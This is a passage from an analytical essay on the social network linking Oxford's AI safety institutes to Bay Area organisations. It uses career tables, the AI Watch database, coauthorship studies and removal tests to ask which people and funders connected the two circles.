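| Helen Toner | — | Open Philanthropy, FHI | OpenAI (board) |
| Owain Evans | — | FHI, CHAI | FHI, CHAI |
| Joe Carlsmith | — | FHI, Open Philanthropy | FHI, Open Philanthropy, Anthropic |
| Andrew Snyder-Beattie | — | FHI | Open Philanthropy |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | — | — | OpenAI (FHI internship undated) |
| Tom Davidson | — | — | Forethought (Open Philanthropy undated) |

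By 2014, only Grace and Beckstead had ties with known dates to both the Oxford and Bay Area circles. From 2015 to 2020, seven people did, or eight if Armstrong held a post at MIRI. Since 2021, at least three people have had such ties (Beckstead, Evans and Carlsmith), or five if Aschenbrenner's and Davidson's undated posts fall in that period.

None of the fifteen people in the table had a post at GPI. Carlsmith came closest, since the institute's director supervised his doctorate. GPI's other known links to California were grants, talks and joint papers. Most of those links would remain if any one of the fifteen were removed.

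### Removing Shulman, Beckstead and Open Philanthropy

Removing Shulman changes the network little. His only dated post before 2015 was at MIRI, so the career records don't show him connecting the two circles by then. From 2015 to 2020, he, Toner and Carlsmith were the three people with ties to both FHI and Open Philanthropy, and a third of the shortest paths between the two organisations ran through each of them. Without Shulman, half would run through each of the other two. Bostrom would have lost a regular co-author and the $5 million fund would have needed another manager, but the organisations would still have had people in common.

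Beckstead mattered more, but only for about two years. In 2014, every path in the table between FHI and Open Philanthropy went through him. By mid-2016, Dewey, another former FHI researcher, had most likely joined Open Philanthropy, and its disclosures named Shulman.

After that, removing Beckstead doesn't disconnect FHI from Open Philanthropy. But he investigated both of the large grants to FHI, which the removal test doesn't capture because it shows only whether a path exists. Without Beckstead and Shulman, Toner and Carlsmith would still connect the two organisations, but neither is known to have recommended any money for FHI.

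Removing Open Philanthropy weakens the connection more than removing any one person does. Of the seven people with ties on both sides from 2015 to 2020, four (Shulman, Beckstead, Toner and Carlsmith) lose their only Bay Area tie in those years. The two circles are still connected, because Brundage and O'Keefe link FHI with OpenAI, and Evans links it with CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. MIRI loses its link to Oxford, unless we count Armstrong.

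Even this result probably understates Open Philanthropy's role, because the test removes the organisation but keeps everyone its money supported. The 2018 award to FHI partly paid for AI governance, the field in which O'Keefe was an affiliate. Without that award, FHI would have had fewer people for OpenAI to hire.

### How common it was to have ties on both sides

All fifteen people are in the table because they had ties to both circles, so the table can't show how unusual such ties were. The selection also distorts the removal test. At least five people besides Evans had links to both FHI and CHAI, but the table shows him as the only link, so deleting him would separate the two.

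Their names come from *AI Watch*, a public database in which Issa Rice has tracked people and organisations in AI safety since October 2017. (Judging by the contact address, Rice is also riceissa, who searched Open Philanthropy's disclosures.) The June 2024 version lists 71 people at FHI. By a hand count, 17 of them, or 24%, are also listed in the Bay Area circle. The table breaks this down by organisation, and some people appear in more than one row.

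| Organisation | People listed | Also listed at FHI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 185 | 9 | 4.9% |
| OpenAI | 363 | 5 | 1.4% |
| CHAI | 122 | 5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | 170 | 0 | 0% |
| Open Philanthropy | 3 | 1 | Too few to say |

The overlap is a larger share of the Oxford group than of the California one. Nearly one in four of the FHI people had a Bay Area listing, so someone in Oxford could easily have found a colleague with a contact in the Bay Area. But someone at OpenAI could have gone years without meeting anyone from FHI.

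The count rises to 25, or 35%, under a looser definition of the Bay Area circle that also includes Ought, AI Impacts, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which all work in the same field.

A harsher test is to remove all fifteen people in the earlier table. Only seven of them (Grace, Shulman, Dewey, Armstrong, Leike, Brundage and Toner) are among the 17, so ten of FHI's 71 would still have a listing in the Bay Area circle. One is Bostrom, whom Rice lists at MIRI. Another is Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. Rice links him with ten organisations, more than anyone else in the database, including FHI, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. If any one person is the main link between the circles, Christiano has at least as good a claim as Shulman or Beckstead, although the listing gives no dates and doesn't show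 how much he did at FHI.

### Gaps and errors in AI Watch

Rice acknowledges in the site's own description, AI Watch, that the database has no firm criteria for inclusion, that former staff and interns are often missing, and that funders are left out on purpose, which is why it lists only three people at Open Philanthropy. Of the 9,061 positions in the database, 6,172 have no end date (some because the person was still there), so it can't show which ties overlapped.

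Comparing the database with people's own CVs turns up other gaps:

- GPI is missing altogether, and Hilary Greaves, its first director, appears among individuals with no affiliation.
- Beckstead is missing too.
- Leike has entries for FHI, MIRI and DeepMind, but not for OpenAI, which he joined in 2021, or Anthropic.
- Leung is listed only at FHI and O'Keefe only at OpenAI, so neither counts as a link.
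- The zero for Anthropic is wrong. Avital Balwit is on its list, and she gave FHI as her affiliation on *Truthful AI* in 2021.
- The same person can appear under two names. Christopher Olah is at OpenAI and Chris Olah at Anthropic.

All of these hide links, but other features of the database exaggerate them. MIRI has never had more than a few dozen staff, but its list of 185 people includes the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, so a listing may mean little more than an advisory title or a donation. Robin Hanson counts as a link between FHI and MIRI, although he worked in Virginia.

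Comparing the two sources gives a rough idea of how many people were missed. Fourteen of the fifteen people in the table of careers had a tie to FHI (the exception is Davidson), but Rice's data shows only seven of them as links to the Bay Area. If it misses half of the other links as well, the true number is about twice the 17 it shows, or 34. This method, which ecologists use to estimate fish populations, assumes that the two sources are independent. Prominent people are more likely to be in both, so 34 is, if anything, too low. Counting only the names in the two sources gives 24 people, or 26 with Balwit and William Saunders, whom Rice lists at FHI and Evans lists at OpenAI.

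The 24% is less certain. People with several affiliations are easier to notice, so they are probably overrepresented among the 71. If 150 people had been attached to FHI, and none of the missing 79 had a Bay Area tie, the share would be 11%. Even so, two dozen people are too many for the connection to have depended on one or two of them throughout, though it could have in a particular year.

### Two studies of who writes with whom

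Joint papers are better evidence of contact than posts, and two groups of researchers have used them to map the field.

Social science doctoral students took 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and linked everyone who had written a paper together. They gave less weight to links from papers with more authors, weighting each link from a paper with n authors by 1/√(n − 1). A link from a two-author paper has a weight of 1, while a link from a report with 26 authors, such as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, would have a weight of 0.2.

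Over 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% had different affiliations on different papers, but these people made up over 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most had changed employers mid-career; fewer were students who had gone on to a company or nonprofit. The students who did the study concluded that a small group of people with several affiliations holds the network together.

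The two percentages seem inconsistent. A quarter of the 1,815 authors is about 454, and 60% of those is 272, but fewer than 182 authors had several affiliations. This is probably because most authors tied at zero. The co-authors of someone with only one paper are all already linked to each other, so no shortest path has to go through that person. If more than three quarters of authors scored zero, far fewer than 454 would be above the cutoff.

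Differences in how many papers people wrote also weaken the conclusion. An author with one paper can't have different affiliations on different papers and has a betweenness of zero. Comparing people who have several affiliations with everyone else therefore partly compares people who wrote many papers with people who wrote one. A fairer comparison would include only authors with two or more papers.

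The results also depend on which papers were chosen. The students started with well-known work, followed prominent researchers and checked their selection against four expert reading lists, to capture what practitioners regard as the canon. One reader objected that the fellowship programme MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers. Fellows may also give their university as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they are.

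A second map, of institutions, showed elite universities at the centre. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had produced the most papers, but their staff wrote papers more often with each other. A reader noticed that Anthropic was close to Oxford on this map, and DeepMind close to Berkeley. That is suggestive, but a dot's position on such a map is not a measurement, and the students didn't test for a divide between Oxford and California.

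In the other study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for brokers between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as biased decisions. They started from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Keywords alone matched many irrelevant papers, so they had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and mapped the 4,564 who had at least two papers.

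About 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. The corresponding figure in the results is for authors rather than papers. There, 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers pass through the best-connected 5% of authors, or roughly 230 people.

Most of this concentration arises because some people have many co-authors, which happens in any field, and only a small part is specific to the gap between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also ran the calculation on randomised networks. The figure was 86.4% when they kept the real network but shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors. It was 77.0% when they rewired the links at random but left each author with as many co-authors as before.

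The removal test is more informative. Deleting the 400 best-connected authors, nearly 9% of the total, cut the share of collaborations that were between the two fields from 16.9% to 9.3%. People in different fields were also slightly less likely to be connected by a short path. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs from different fields could reach each other, compared with 19.3% of pairs from the same field. Within seven steps the figures were 33.8% and 34.8%, a difference that could be chance.

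The abstract of the 2025 version said that collaboration between the fields depends on "a handful of critical brokers". The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits that sentence, possibly just to save space.

Neither study measures the connection between Oxford and the Bay Area, and conference papers would be a poor source for this. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, technical reports and everything before 2020, which excludes Drexler's report on AI services, the malicious-use report and nearly everything that FHI and MIRI wrote together. Their method could still be used on a better collection of papers, with authors labelled by city instead of by field, and they have published their code. The comparison with shuffled labels would be essential, because otherwise a few prolific authors would seem to connect any two groups.

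### Forums, conferences and funders

The two circles might have been in touch regardless of who moved between them. In the example of X, if all six people in Oxford and Berkeley read the same forum, the forum can be counted as another member of the network. Eight of the nine pairs then have a shorter route through the forum than through X. The ninth pair, X's two direct contacts, has equally short routes through both, so X gets half a point for it. Half a point out of 21 pairs gives X a score of about 0.02, down from 0.6.

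The early history of the two circles fits this picture, since *Overcoming Bias* and Yudkowsky's 2008 talk in Oxford both came before anyone is known to have held posts in both. Sandberg says FHI circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* to attendees of its January 2011 conference. FHI later took part in the AI conferences that the Future of Life Institute organised in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in California in 2017.

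A donor in California could also learn about FHI's funding problems on LessWrong without knowing anyone in Oxford. Sandberg quotes a comment there in which FHI explained that it lacked unrestricted money and so had to do some less relevant work to win academic grants.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, gives the most developed version of this explanation. It describes how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and how those ideas spread through online community-building (careers advice and web forums), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, says in a summary of an earlier talk on this research that the community's members are dispersed across the tech industry, academia and policy organisations, which keeps them involved in the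 wider debate about AI.

Each of the four worked between Oxford and the Bay Area. Bill Hibbard, for instance, connected with the Singularity Institute in 2012 through its open prize competition, without needing anyone to introduce him. People in both places could argue about the same forecasts from the surveys of AI researchers.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests why such channels mattered so much in this field. It describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. In most disciplines, journals and academic societies connect people regardless of their personal relationships. In AI safety, much of that connection came through websites, workshops and a few donors, which people in Oxford and Berkeley shared.

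There were also ties between the institutions themselves. In an undated job notice, the Future of Humanity Institute named MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and GPI among the organisations it worked closely with. The notice can't be much older than 2018, when GPI opened. An employer has a reason to sound well connected, but the joint papers and shared staff make the claim believable.

Individuals still mattered, because people with contacts in both places helped to build the channels that later made such contacts less necessary. Rice credits the EA Forum, which opened in 2014, to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, the nonprofit Rethink Charity and Ryan Carey, who announced it on LessWrong. Carey is also one of the 17 people with listings on both sides, at FHI, MIRI and OpenAI. Grace in Berkeley and Evans in Oxford worked with others on the 2017 survey of AI researchers.

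It is also hard to learn some things from forums, such as how well an institute supervises its junior staff. Beckstead was well placed to judge this at FHI. Personal contacts probably mattered more for grants and jobs, where someone had to judge a person or an institute, than for spreading ideas.

As the field has grown, any one person has come to matter less. In 2012 the staff of FHI and MIRI were few enough to have breakfast together, and a single friendship might connect a large share of the field. By one rough estimate, about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025.

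The closure of FHI in April 2024 is the closest thing to a test of whether shared channels, such as forums and funders, are enough to keep the two circles in touch. Since then, none of the fifteen people in the table of careers is known to have held posts in both circles at once, but contact has continued, for instance through Forethought's seminars and its desks in Berkeley. Many of the people involved first met while FHI was open, however, and two and a half years is too short to tell whether the shared channels would be enough once those friendships fade.
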